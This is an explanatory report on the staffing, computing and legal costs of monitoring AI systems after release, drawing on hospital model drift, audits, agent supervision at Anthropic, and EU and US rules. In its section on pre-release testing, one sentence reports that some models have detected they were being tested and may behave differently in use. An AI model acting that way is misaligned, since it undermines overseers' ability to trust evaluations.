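# The cost of monitoring AI systems after release, and when there is too much for humans to review

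## Why AI systems need checking after release

Post-release monitoring is the repeated measurement of an AI system's inputs, outputs and effects while people use it. Developers test most systems before release, but the results can become outdated as a system's users, data and often its software change over the following years. Monitoring takes staff time, computing and money for as long as the system stays in use. For some of this work, a person reads the system's inputs or outputs and judges whether it got the case right. People can review every case if a system handles forty a day, but not if it handles forty million.

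In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) built a model that estimates how likely each child arriving at the emergency department of a children's hospital in Perth, Western Australia, is to need a bed, based on what the triage nurse records. The sum of the day's probabilities is a forecast of the beds the hospital will need. They ran the model through five years of past records in date order, as if it had been live. The hospital admits about 38 children a day through its emergency department. The forecasts from a version that they never retrained were off by an average of 2.73 beds a day in 2019 and 10.6 in 2024, by which time it was forecasting too few beds. A version that they retrained every week was off by about 1.8 beds a day in 2024. The version without retraining became less accurate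 because the children who came in from early 2022, when COVID-19 cases in Western Australia peaked, no longer resembled those in its training data.

Suppose a government department gives an AI system a billion documents and asks for a ten-page report on what they say. An official can read the report in a quarter of an hour, but this won't reveal what the system left out or got wrong. Someone would have to check the documents themselves, and nobody can read a billion of them. Checking a few important ones isn't enough either, because the evidence is scattered across the whole collection. *CorpusQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about whole document collections, covers questions of this kind, but even its largest collections, at 10 million tokens (word fragments), are tiny compared with a billion documents. *ReadingMachine* (2026), which presents a method for reading large collections with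 language models, points out that each further document costs much less to read when a machine does it. The cost of having a person check the machine's reading does not fall in the same way.

The Perth hospital learns how many children it admitted each day, so it gets the correct answer without extra work, but the department never receives a correct report to compare with the one it got.

### Monitoring, re-assessment, maintenance and review

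In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) count any type of measurement as monitoring once a system is at least partly in operation. Their categories range from whether the system still works as intended to how it affects society. At the hospital, comparing each day's forecast with the number of beds filled is monitoring.

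Re-assessment means repeating some or all of the tests that a system passed before release, on a schedule or after a change. It uses test cases with known answers, whereas monitoring uses the inputs the system receives in use. Maintenance means changing the system, its data or its tests. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026), a paper on the software development life cycle, includes in maintenance the recurring work of retraining the model, relabelling data, adapting to new database layouts and updating the tests.

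Human review is narrower than any of these. A person reads an item, such as a triage note with its forecast or a chatbot's reply, and judges whether the AI handled it correctly. An automated reviewer is a program, often another language model, that makes that judgment instead. Both are ways of measuring, but some monitoring needs neither. For example, the hospital can count beds without reading any notes. "Human oversight" is a broader term, which *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines as deliberate human activity that includes both monitoring a system and intervening when something needs correcting.

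### Where the recurring work comes from

**Drift** is a change over time in the data, the users or the world that makes a system less accurate. *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study, mentions mundane causes such as shifts in how common a disease is, new treatment guidelines and a switch of laboratory hardware.

Changes in record-keeping can harm a model's performance as much as changes in the patients. In 2008 a Boston hospital replaced the record software in its intensive care units, which changed the code for "Heart Rate" from 211 to 220045. Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, trained models on the hospital's earlier years to predict deaths in intensive care and tested them on later ones. They scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random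 patient who died above a random one who survived (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). In the worst case the score fell by 0.29 after the switch. When experts grouped the 181 raw measurements into 68 clinical concepts, so that both codes counted as heart rate, the fall was only 0.06. Grouping the codes automatically worked less well, so the better fix needed people who knew what the codes meant.

Drift can also come from a change in how often the predicted event happens. The US Veterans Health Administration scores more than five million patients a year for their risk of hospital admission or death within 90 days. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examined the tenth of patients with the highest scores. Precision, the share of those patients who did die or enter hospital, fell from 18.3% for the 2016 scores to 14.3% for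 the 2020 scores, with an estimated 18,288 more false positives. This was mostly because the share of all patients who died or entered hospital fell from 3.8% to 3.0%, which left fewer true cases to fill a group of fixed size. By the paper's figures, the score caught about 48% of the true cases in both years, so it was about as good at identifying them as before. Staff working from the high-scoring group would still have spent more of their time on false positives.

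Kolla and colleagues found no significant drift between 2016 and 2018. *High Time for Pathology AI* also calls decay a risk rather than a certainty, though it cites a study that found decay in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset. Organisations will often pay for monitoring that finds no change.

**Updates by the vendor** matter because many organisations use a model that another company runs and changes. *AI Assurance* (2026) gives the example of a travel assistant instructed to recommend non-stop flights first. After an unannounced model update, it sometimes stops doing so. No error message appears, and the problem goes on for weeks before anyone notices it in the satisfaction scores. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, add that users learn from experience when to trust a system, and that an update can make this experience misleading without their noticing. Announcing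 every change would overwhelm users with notices. Refusing all updates would not solve the problem either, they argue, because conditions change while the system stays the same, as happened with the frozen model in Perth.

**New uses** take a system to people or tasks it wasn't built for. Researchers used US veterans' data to develop the Computational Barthel Index Tool, which predicts who will come to depend on others for everyday activities. *External validation and adaptation of the Computational Barthel Index Tool* reports that accuracy fell when the tool was applied to nursing-home residents outside the veterans' system, and that some of the models did only modestly better than chance on longer forecasts. Adapting the models to local data recovered much of the lost accuracy. A general chatbot gains a new use whenever a new group of people starts using it, and the operator may not hear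 of it.

Checking after release can reveal faults that a model had from the start. Epic, a US maker of hospital record software, sells a widely used model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that independent evaluations found the first version performed poorly. A second version followed in November 2022. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) scored this version in two ways on 31,951 hospital stays. The usual method, which takes only each patient's highest score before sepsis set in, gave an AUROC of 0.86. Counting every prediction gave 0.62, with a precision of 4%, or 24 false alarms for each correct one. Only the second method comes close to what a nurse on the ward sees.

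**Changes in the rules** can alter a system's inputs or what counts as a correct output. In October 2015 the United States replaced its official list of diagnosis codes, ICD-9, with ICD-10. *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records* tracks a model for heart failure and stroke whose training data ended in 2013. The model's accuracy fell gradually for two years, then dropped fast between October and December 2015. A new treatment guideline instead changes the correct output, so the same advice from the system can become wrong from one day to the next.

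### Why tests before release cannot do the job

Much of what goes wrong after an AI system is released depends on facts that didn't exist when the developer tested it, so a better test would not have helped. For example, no test in 2007 could have included a heart rate filed under the code 220045, because that code didn't exist yet. Rao and colleagues give further reasons for checking systems after release that apply even when conditions don't change. Most tests take place in controlled settings that leave out the variety of real use. The same input can produce different outputs on different runs, so a passed test shows only a sample of what the system may do. Some models have also detected that they were being tested, so they may behave differently in use.

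Agents, systems that take many steps on their own, are much harder to test fully before release. The developer of a bed-forecasting model can list its inputs and outputs. An agent chooses its own next step, and with ten possible actions at each of twenty steps, it has 10²⁰ possible paths through a task. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that because developers build agents to work flexibly, without step-by-step instructions, nobody can list all the action sequences and failures in advance. Testing many-step behaviour also costs substantially more than testing single answers, and they consider reliable coverage out of reach for most organisations that deploy agents. Agents therefore have to be checked while they are in use.

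### One turn of the monitoring cycle

Monitoring usually follows a cycle of six steps: log, measure, compare with a threshold, investigate, repair, and re-test. The Perth model can serve as an example, using invented thresholds.

Logging takes machine time. The system stores each triage record with the model's version and the probability it produced. People decide once what to keep and for how long, and privacy limits what they may keep.

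Measuring a model's errors also takes only machine time when outcomes become known without human review. Each night a script subtracts the forecast from the number of children admitted. The veterans' score can be checked against outcomes too, but only after 90 days. A chatbot's answers or a report on a billion documents have no later outcome to check against, so a human or automated reviewer has to judge them, and the human hours can grow without limit. Somebody also has to choose the right measure. The frozen Perth model's bed error almost quadrupled while its AUROC fell only from 0.852 to 0.799. The model still ranked the children fairly well but got the total badly wrong, so a hospital that tracked only AUROC would have seen little cause for alarm.

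Once people have agreed on a threshold, checking the error against it takes one line of code. The hospital might set a warning at a monthly average error of four beds and suspend the forecast at eight. Because bed numbers vary anyway, *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) proposes a formal two-sample test of whether data from before and after release differ by more than chance would explain.

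Investigating a problem takes time, nearly all of it from skilled people. IHI, the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, describes organisations that make a clinician, a data scientist and an IT specialist jointly responsible for each model. These three have to find out whether the patients changed, a data feed broke or the vendor altered something, because each needs a different repair. *High Time for Pathology AI* advises against retraining a model without first investigating the cause. The Boston records support this advice, because most of the models that Nestor and colleagues retrained every year on all earlier data still did not recover quickly from the change of codes.

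The repair itself may be quick. Retraining the Perth model takes about five minutes on four high-end graphics processors, and going back to the previous version takes a few minutes if someone kept a copy. But mapping old codes to new ones requires experts.

Re-testing starts with machine time and ends with human time. *RADE* (2026), a framework for operating language-model systems, proposes running the old and the new version on the same fixed set of requests and computing

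D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)],

where gₜ(x) is the kind of outcome version t chooses for request x: answer, decline, pass to a human, or authorise an action. If 130 of 10,000 requests change outcome, D is 0.013, and people have 130 requests to inspect. Some of the changes may be improvements. The measure misses an answer that was right before and is wrong now, since both count as "answer", so *RADE* pairs it with a separate check of correctness. After that a responsible person approves the new version and the logging starts again.

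Monitoring works only if someone is responsible for acting on the results. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes plans at Stanford Health Care that specify the metrics, when to review them, who must respond when they change, and what that person then does.

### Too many, too hard, too fast

Human review can fail because designers have limited resources, because AI systems act too fast, or because they act in ways too complex to follow. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) mentions all three reasons together. A remedy for one may do nothing for another, so it helps to keep them separate, though writers on AI often conflate them.

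Volume is the problem when a competent person could judge any single item but there are too many to review, as with a million customer-service replies. Hiring more reviewers helps until it becomes unaffordable.

When a reviewer can't tell whether a long technical argument is sound, adding equally qualified reviewers helps little. Most research on scalable oversight, meaning methods that let people supervise AI work they could not check unaided, addresses this problem. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. In their experiments, people who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant did better on hard questions than the assistant alone or people without it.

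Human review comes too late when an action takes effect before anyone can finish reading about it. An agent can delete a file or make a payment faster than its user can read the step, and Mitchell and colleagues describe agents producing intermediate actions faster than users can meaningfully review them. The remedy is to delay the action until someone has reviewed it or to make it reversible. Delay is usually possible for decisions made by a court or a hospital board, but not for those made by a self-driving car.

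Real cases mix the three. OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) treated summaries of whole books as a test case for outputs that are "difficult or time-consuming" for people to evaluate. Someone who has read a novel can judge a summary of it without much difficulty, but reading the novel takes time. The billion documents present the same problem on a much larger scale, even if perhaps no single page would be hard for an ordinary reader.

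The main subject from here on is volume, which has had less attention in AI research than difficulty. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that a 2016 definition of scalable oversight was about making good use of limited human effort. Even so, the paper reports no known published work on how people could keep up with AI output in bulk, such as the programs and experimental results from automated research. Lawyers have more experience with the problem because they have had to search millions of documents for lawsuits.

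## What monitoring and re-assessment cost

A short formula covers most of what an organisation pays each year to keep checking an AI system after release:

C = F + cn + rk

F is the fixed cost, which the organisation pays even in a year when hardly anyone uses the system. It includes dashboards, log storage and the salaries of the people responsible. During the year, the organisation also checks n items at an average cost of c each and carries out k re-assessments at a cost of r each.

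If an organisation checks a fixed share s of the N items its system handles, then n = sN, and the checking cost, cn, grows in proportion to N. The price per item, c, depends on who or what does the checking. It is close to zero for the bed forecasts in Perth, which a script checks. For a chatbot's reply, it is a few minutes' wages when a person reads it, and between the two when an automated reviewer does.

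The fixed cost and the re-assessment cost, rk, grow mainly with the number of systems. Log storage grows with use, but a million replies of 300 words take up only about two gigabytes. An organisation doesn't fully control k, because vendor updates to the model and changes in the rules can require re-assessments beyond those it schedules.

An example with invented prices shows how differently the terms grow. Suppose a company's chatbot sends a million replies a year. The company spends $60,000 on fixed costs, $20,000 on having people check 1% of the replies at $2 each, and $20,000 on four re-assessments at $5,000 each, for a total of $100,000. If the chatbot grows to ten million replies, the checking cost rises to $200,000 and the total to $280,000. If the company instead splits the original million replies evenly among ten separate chatbots, each with its own fixed costs and re-assessments,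 the total is $820,000. A hospital with separate models for sepsis, readmissions and bed demand is closer to the company with ten chatbots.

The formula leaves out repairs, whose cost is hard to predict because it depends on what has gone wrong. It also leaves out the paperwork that regulators require and the harm from errors that nobody catches.

### A forecasting system at IBM

Published figures for these costs are rare. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment*, cite a review of 117 economic evaluations of AI. Only 28% of the evaluations reported the cost of putting the system in place, and 57% reported the cost of running it.

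Building and maintenance costs are both available for a forecasting system at IBM, which Thompson and colleagues described in 2021. It cost $1,765,000 to build and $242,840 a year to maintain, so yearly maintenance is about 14% of the building cost. Over five years, maintenance adds up to $1,214,200, or about 69% of the building cost. Discounting at 5% a year, which counts later payments for less than present ones, lowers that share to about 60%. Without discounting, total maintenance overtakes the building cost during the eighth year. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same case to study how far it pays to automate a task.

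So a manager who approved the system on its building cost alone would have missed about two-fifths of the five-year bill. But this figure comes from only one system at one computer company. A hospital or a town council might pay more because it has to hire people with the skills, or less because it does less of this work.

A single yearly total also can't be divided among the terms of the formula. Maintenance usually means retraining and repairs as well as monitoring, and the total doesn't show how the cost would change if the company made ten times as many forecasts. Forecasts are also cheap to check, unlike output that someone has to read.

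The 14% figure also does not apply to systems that an organisation rents. Li and colleagues note that companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already sell the use of their models at a known price per use. A hospital that rents a model has spent almost nothing on building it, so 14% of what it spent would be a very poor guide to the cost of checking the model's output.

### The Stanford audit

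*Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* (Lu, Sattler and colleagues, 2022) reports a re-assessment that took a measured 115 person-hours, spread over eight to ten months. The team audited two models at Stanford's hospitals that estimate a patient's risk of dying within a year. Doctors can use the estimates to decide which patients to talk to about their wishes for the end of life. Epic sells one model, which uses 46 facts about each patient, and Stanford built the other, which uses 13,189. The team tested Epic's model in primary care, and both models on the cancer wards and in general hospital medicine.

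Much of the design came from the need to get correct answers with little time and effort. Waiting to see which patients died would have taken a year or two, so the team asked clinicians whether they would be surprised if a given patient died within that time. An answer of "no" counted as high risk. To encourage replies, the team offered chocolates in two of the three departments. The answers are a rough substitute for the real outcome. In the 16 studies that Lu and colleagues cite, clinicians asked this question had identified between 12% and 93% of the patients who died within a year.

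The team also worked out in advance how few answers it could manage with. It wanted to compare the number of high-risk patients with the number the model predicted, and to know that ratio to within roughly a third either way. Its sample sizes match the formula

n = (1 − p) / (p × 0.151²),

where p is the share of patients who are at high risk. The team expected 70% on the cancer wards, 40% in hospital medicine and 20% in primary care, which gave minimums of 19, 66 and 176 patients. If only 1% were at high risk, the same precision would take about 4,300. Checking for something rare is therefore much more expensive than checking for something common, even when each answer costs the same.

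The audit produced useful results. In hospital medicine, Stanford's model flagged 69% of the patients whom doctors considered at high risk, and Epic's flagged 20%. On the cancer wards, the figures were 89% and 27%. Part of the gap arose because Epic's model ran there with a high threshold and flagged far fewer patients overall. Both models missed more of the high-risk patients among Hispanic or Latino men whose recorded race was "Other". The team presented the audit to ten clinicians, who all said the models' overall performance would affect whether they used them.

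At an assumed $100 an hour, the 115 hours come to $11,500, or about $5,750 a model. That is not much for a large hospital. Auditing 50 models once a year, at the same number of hours per model, would take 2,875 hours, or about 1.4 person-years. That also seems affordable, though it covers only the audits and not the investigations and repairs that follow from them. Both models produce a single number for each patient, whereas an audit of a system that writes clinical notes would need people to read the notes.

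The eight to ten months may be a bigger problem than the 115 hours of work. One person working full time could do that work in about three weeks, so most of the time must have been spent waiting. The two cancer doctors, for example, gave their answers only while they were on ward duty, between August 2021 and March 2022. The surveyed clinicians most often named poor demographic data and lack of access to data as barriers to routine audits, and hiring more auditors would not remove either. A model can fail much faster than an audit on this timetable can be completed. The heart failure and stroke model described earlier lost much of its accuracy within three months when the diagnosis codes changed in 2015. An audit as slow as Stanford's would have found the fault long after the damage was done, so hospitals also need checks that take less work and run all the time.

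### Routine monitoring in hospitals

Stanford Health Care now has a framework for such checks, which Keyes and colleagues published in December 2025. It covers both older predictive models and generative ones, and divides monitoring into three kinds. System integrity monitoring checks whether the software is running properly, including its uptime, its errors, and any side effects of changes to the computer systems around it. Performance monitoring checks whether the output stays accurate as medical practice changes and the incoming data changes with it. Impact monitoring checks whether clinicians and patients still benefit.

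The three differ a good deal in cost. Software can watch for crashes continuously at a low fixed cost. Checking accuracy requires correct answers to compare with the model's output, and these may be free or may have to come from clinicians, as in the audit. Impact needs its own check because a model can be running and accurate while no one on the ward looks at its output. It is probably the hardest to measure, since someone has to find out what doctors did with the output and whether it helped.

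Under Stanford's plans, the staff responsible for each measure may have to update the system, modify it or take it out of use. They need time set aside for this, and that time is part of F even in years when nothing goes wrong. Keyes and colleagues list effort and cost among the obstacles for health systems with limited resources. They also mention that departments in a large organisation may have conflicting priorities and different ideas of success, which money alone won't resolve.

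Monitoring proved useful at UW Health, a hospital system in Wisconsin that uses software to listen to consultations and draft the doctor's notes. A team there reviews the monitoring data every week. According to Wang and Wang, the accuracy of the diagnosis codes in the documentation fell from 79% to 35% after a change to a note template. Staff noticed the fall in a weekly review, but then had to redesign the template, retrain users and change how they introduced new users to the tool. Without the review, the hospital might have gone on producing poor records for months.

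Routine checking by users is harder to price because they do it alongside their other work. In three Taiwanese hospitals, a language model drafts the notes that nurses hand over at the end of a shift, and the nurses inspect, correct and confirm every draft. Running the model cost between $1,871 and $2,464 a month for all three hospitals together, and the hospitals estimated that it saved between 474 and 981 hours of nursing time a month. The model may be well worth its cost, but Wang and Wang point out that a saved hour lowers spending only if the hospital cuts overtime or changes its staffing. Similarly, an hour of monitoring raises spending only if the hospital pays for more overtime or staff. If a nurse or data analyst fits the checking in between other duties, it doesn't appear as an added expense, but some other task goes undone.

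Few studies have measured the work of checking. At UCI Health in California, researchers counted 1,804 word-level edits to AI drafts from 200 consultations, about nine per consultation, but nobody timed the edits. A year-long controlled study of eye doctors in Germany found no significant increase in revisions among those using an AI documentation tool, even though senior doctors still reviewed the notes. So having people check every note does not necessarily add work, at least when they already checked each other's notes.

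Withdrawing an AI system can also take staff time, on top of the money and work already put into it. A government hospital in Southeast Asia launched an information chatbot across all its departments in December 2023 and shut it down in February 2025, after a cost-benefit review prompted by low use and overlap with other systems. By then the hospital had paid for licences, secure hosting and support, and departments had kept the chatbot's content up to date on top of their normal work. A survey after several British hospitals withdrew a tool for reading chest X-rays found that the withdrawal itself made work for staff, though only 21.4% of those asked replied. None of the studies in Wang and Wang's review gives the full cost to a hospital of an AI system over its life.

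### How many hospitals monitor at all

Thorough monitoring seems to be uncommon, though the evidence is indirect. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* cites a review in which only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) included a plan for surveillance after release. This figure doesn't measure how many hospitals monitor their tools, since a hospital can monitor a tool that has no plan or ignore the plan it was given.

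According to a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), most radiology AI in use lacks robust performance monitoring. IHI believes most health systems lack both the staff and the funding to monitor AI comprehensively.

*Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* found in interviews that most institutions monitored their models ad hoc. A chief medical informatics officer at a large academic hospital said that about five years earlier "we weren't monitoring anything", and that the hospital started with a rule to check each model once a year. Large academic hospitals have more data scientists than most hospitals, so smaller hospitals probably monitor less.

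The lapses have had consequences. KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money* describes an algorithm at the University of Pennsylvania's hospitals that reminds doctors to discuss end-of-life wishes with cancer patients. During the pandemic it became 7 percentage points worse at predicting who would die. Ravi Parikh, who led the study that found this, said it had failed hundreds of times to prompt the discussion. In the same article Robert Califf, then head of the FDA, doubted that any US health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical use. The Stanford audit suggests that this was too strong, at least for models that produce a single score. Nigam Shah, Stanford Health Care's chief data scientist and one of the auditors, was more worried about the money. Using a hypothetical figure, he asked, "if it increases the cost of care by 20%, is that viable?"

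### People who supervise agents

In hospitals, the people who monitor an AI system are often not the people who use it. Programmers who work with AI agents do both at once, and checking has become a large part of their job.

Garousi (2026), in *Human Oversight and Overload*, defines the oversight burden in software engineering as the total effort of reviewing, validating, repairing and integrating what AI produces. Garousi argues that AI speeds up coding while people's capacity to review code stays about the same, and that beyond some point, extra generated code takes longer to check and integrate than it saved in writing. The burden also grows with the size and vagueness of the request. An engineer can check a test for one named function at a glance, but a request for a complete shop system returns thousands of lines of code and many hidden decisions.

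The argument is plausible, but Garousi gives no measurements to support it. The article draws on eight sources, seven of them blogs, LinkedIn posts and similar pieces by practitioners. Its graph of productivity against hidden cost is illustrative and isn't based on data. It also gives no figures for the hours in the formula.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published figures about its own staff. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the agents that employees directed interactively were working six hours for every hour worked by a person. It describes human attention as the bottleneck for what the agents can produce. A news article about the study, *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), cites its findings that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions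 waiting for a person's input, and that the share of employees' interactive sessions devoted to "meta-work", or managing agents, rose from 10% to 22%.

*Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) also estimates how long employees would need just to read what their own agents write in a week, assuming a reading speed of 250 words a minute. It gives the results by department and compares them with a 40-hour week.

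| Department | Hours to read one week of agent output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

At the assumed speed, reading about 6.4 million words takes 424 hours. A week has only 168, so one engineer could not keep up even by reading nonstop. Judging whether the words are right would take even longer. But nobody needs to read all of them, because much of what a coding agent writes is intermediate work, and a program can run the finished code against tests.

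These numbers don't convert easily into a cost. An agent can wait overnight for an answer without taking any of its user's time, so the 80% measures how far people lag behind their agents, not how many hours they spend supervising them. Hochstein notes that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. The meta-work figure counts sessions rather than hours, and it covers more than checking. Hochstein's examples include writing specifications for runs with many agents and building an agent that sorts other agents' requests. The infrastructure group had the highest share of meta-work, at 29%.

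Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) explains how Anthropic arrived at a ratio of six agent hours to one human hour. Anthropic added up the running time of interactive sessions, left out any wait longer than 30 minutes, and assumed that each employee works 40 hours a week. Shorter waits therefore seem to count as agent hours, so the agents may have done less than six hours of actual work for each human hour. The ratio would also be lower if employees work more than 40 hours a week.

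Anthropic is unusual because it sells these agents, its staff have early access to them and feel pressure to use them for everything, and it tripled in size within a year. The median employee now spends 20% more time in meetings, but some of that increase comes from the company's growth rather than from AI. Wilmers and colleagues also caution that employees who take up new tools are not a random sample. A law firm or an insurer is unlikely to see the same percentages, but it may see the same trend if it uses agents as heavily.

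Some of the time people spend supervising agents may be avoidable. An engineer in the study compared the agents to children who ask for help with equal alarm whether they want a juice box opened or are bleeding from a cut finger. When every request looks equally urgent, a person has to open each one to find out which matters. Agents that correctly marked their requests by importance would save some of that time.

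### Whether the costs will fall

Most of these figures come from early adopters. Stanford's auditors had to work out their method as they went, but a second audit could reuse their messages to clinicians, data links and code. Tools should also get cheaper as more organisations buy them. On this view, a budget for the next decade based on the prices of the first few years would be too high.

Economic theory supports the objection for some of the terms. Li and colleagues show that when many firms share one AI system, they also share its fixed development cost, but the cost of running it still rises with total use. The same reasoning should hold for monitoring. In the invented example, ten chatbots with separate staff and tests cost $820,000 a year to monitor. If one team with one dashboard monitors all ten, the total falls to $280,000. If all ten also use the same underlying model and one set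 of tests covers them all, it falls to $100,000, the cost of monitoring a single chatbot with the same total traffic.

*Large language models require a new form of oversight* proposes a similar approach for hospitals. A hospital that uses a language model for many tasks would monitor the abilities those tasks have in common, instead of monitoring each task separately. According to the paper, this would probably be more practical, but the monitoring infrastructure would likely still be expensive, particularly where language models act as the judges, and hard to afford for institutions with few resources or no existing data systems. Sharing monitoring among tasks helps a hospital with many tasks more than a small one with two AI tools. Half a data scientist's salary is also a larger share of a budget for 5,000 patients than of one for 500,000.

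Some faults are also local. The fall in accuracy at UW Health followed a change to a note template, and the confusion over heart rates in Boston came from one hospital's new record software. A vendor that monitored its model centrally, across hundreds of customers, could easily miss both, so each hospital would still need someone who knew its records.

The computing part of monitoring seems the most likely to become cheaper. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of academic and practitioners' writing, counts eight reports of monitoring cost and computing overhead as a problem and 14 attempts to address it, including smaller evaluator models and sampling rates that adapt to conditions. People's time goes into supplying correct answers to compare outputs with, and the review counts 15 reports of a lack of such answers and eight attempts to address it.

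Experience doesn't seem to have reduced the total so far. Anthropic has as much practice with agents as any company and builds its own tools for supervising them, yet the share of sessions spent on meta-work more than doubled. Each check may still have become quicker. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the company's engineers made five times as many code commits (saved changes to the software) as six months earlier. If the time to check each commit had halved, checking them all would still have taken two and a half times as long. Quicker checks lower the yearly cost only if the number of items people check grows more slowly than the time per check falls. When a system's use is growing, that usually means checking a smaller share of its output.

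## What the law requires after release

The law may set a minimum amount of checking, which limits how much an organisation can save by doing less. The European Union has the broadest rules. Nearly all the recurring work required by its AI Act is for "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as hiring, education, policing, migration control and access to essential services. AI can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product regulated under the laws listed in Annex I, such as a medical device. An ordinary customer-service chatbot usually falls outside both lists.

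### Duties under the EU AI Act

The Act divides the work between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. If a software company sells a supermarket chain a system that ranks job applicants, the software company is the provider and the chain is the deployer.

*Article 14*, which the European Commission publishes with the 2026 amendments marked, requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves oddly, disregard or reverse any output, and stop it. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. The provider does the design work mostly once, but the deployer needs someone to oversee the system for as long as it is in use.

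*Article 26* requires the deployer, here the supermarket chain, to follow the provider's instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The chain must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and stop using it if it may present a serious risk. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organisational chart is not enough to prove compliance. It advises deployers to record who the reviewer is, what that person may decide, what triggers an intervention and whom to alert.

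*Article 72* requires the software company to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and to use them to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. Some of the data can come from customers, and combining data from several customers could reveal faults that no single customer would notice.

Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authorities within 15 days of becoming aware of them. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider then has to investigate and correct the fault, but it must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could hide the cause, such as by retraining the model. Because the deadlines start only when the provider learns of an incident, they do little good if nobody is monitoring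 the system.

For AI in medical devices, the Act limits these reports to breaches of fundamental rights, because other EU rules already make device manufacturers report injuries.

### When the EU duties start

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, including Articles 14 and 26, partly because the technical standards were late. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management.

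The start date for Articles 72 and 73 is less clear, because the amendment did not expressly postpone the chapter they belong to. Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation, lists both as applicable since 2 August 2026 for AI in Annex I products. The *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* from Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, give the later dates for incident reports. The later dates seem more plausible, because the rules that define a high-risk system don't apply until then, and neither do the requirements that providers must check against under Article 72.

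The Act will also exempt most systems already on the market unless their design changes significantly after the new start date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Providers can keep selling new copies of an old system. This rewards companies for leaving a system's design alone, even though the Perth forecasts show how much worse an unchanged model can become. The effect will depend largely on whether regulators treat retraining on new data as a significant design change.

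Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has mainly given itself more time. This is broadly right for the recurring duties. The Commission lost its power to impose a standard template for monitoring plans and will publish a voluntary one by 2 September 2027, but providers must still have a plan and carry it out.

### Approving updates in advance

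In the United States, a significant change to an authorised medical device usually needs a new submission to the FDA, which makes it expensive to retrain a device's model often. In December 2022 Congress let the FDA approve predetermined change control plans, in which a maker describes future changes and gets permission for them ahead of time.

The maker of a program that looks for bleeding on brain scans, for example, first lists the changes it expects to make, such as retraining on scans from more hospitals or accepting images from another brand of scanner. The changes must be specific and must generally keep the device within its intended use.

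For each change, the maker then writes a protocol that covers which data it will collect, how it will keep test scans separate from training scans, how it will retrain the model, which tests the new version must pass, and how it will release the update and inform users. The maker also assesses the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. The FDA reviews the whole plan as part of the application to market the device.

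When the maker retrains the model, it follows the protocol. Under the plan, it can release the new version without a new submission only if that version passes every test and the maker documents the result. A change that the plan doesn't cover, such as looking for tumours as well as bleeding, falls under the usual rules. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new submission too.

The cost of one re-assessment, r, consists of testing and submission, and an approved plan removes the submission cost. In an invented example, testing an update costs $20,000 and a submission costs $60,000 in staff time and fees. Four significant updates a year would then cost $320,000 without a plan and $80,000 with one, so a plan that cost $100,000 to prepare would pay for itself within the first year. The maker can also respond to drift sooner, because it doesn't have to wait for the agency. The plan saves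 nothing on minor changes, which never needed a submission.

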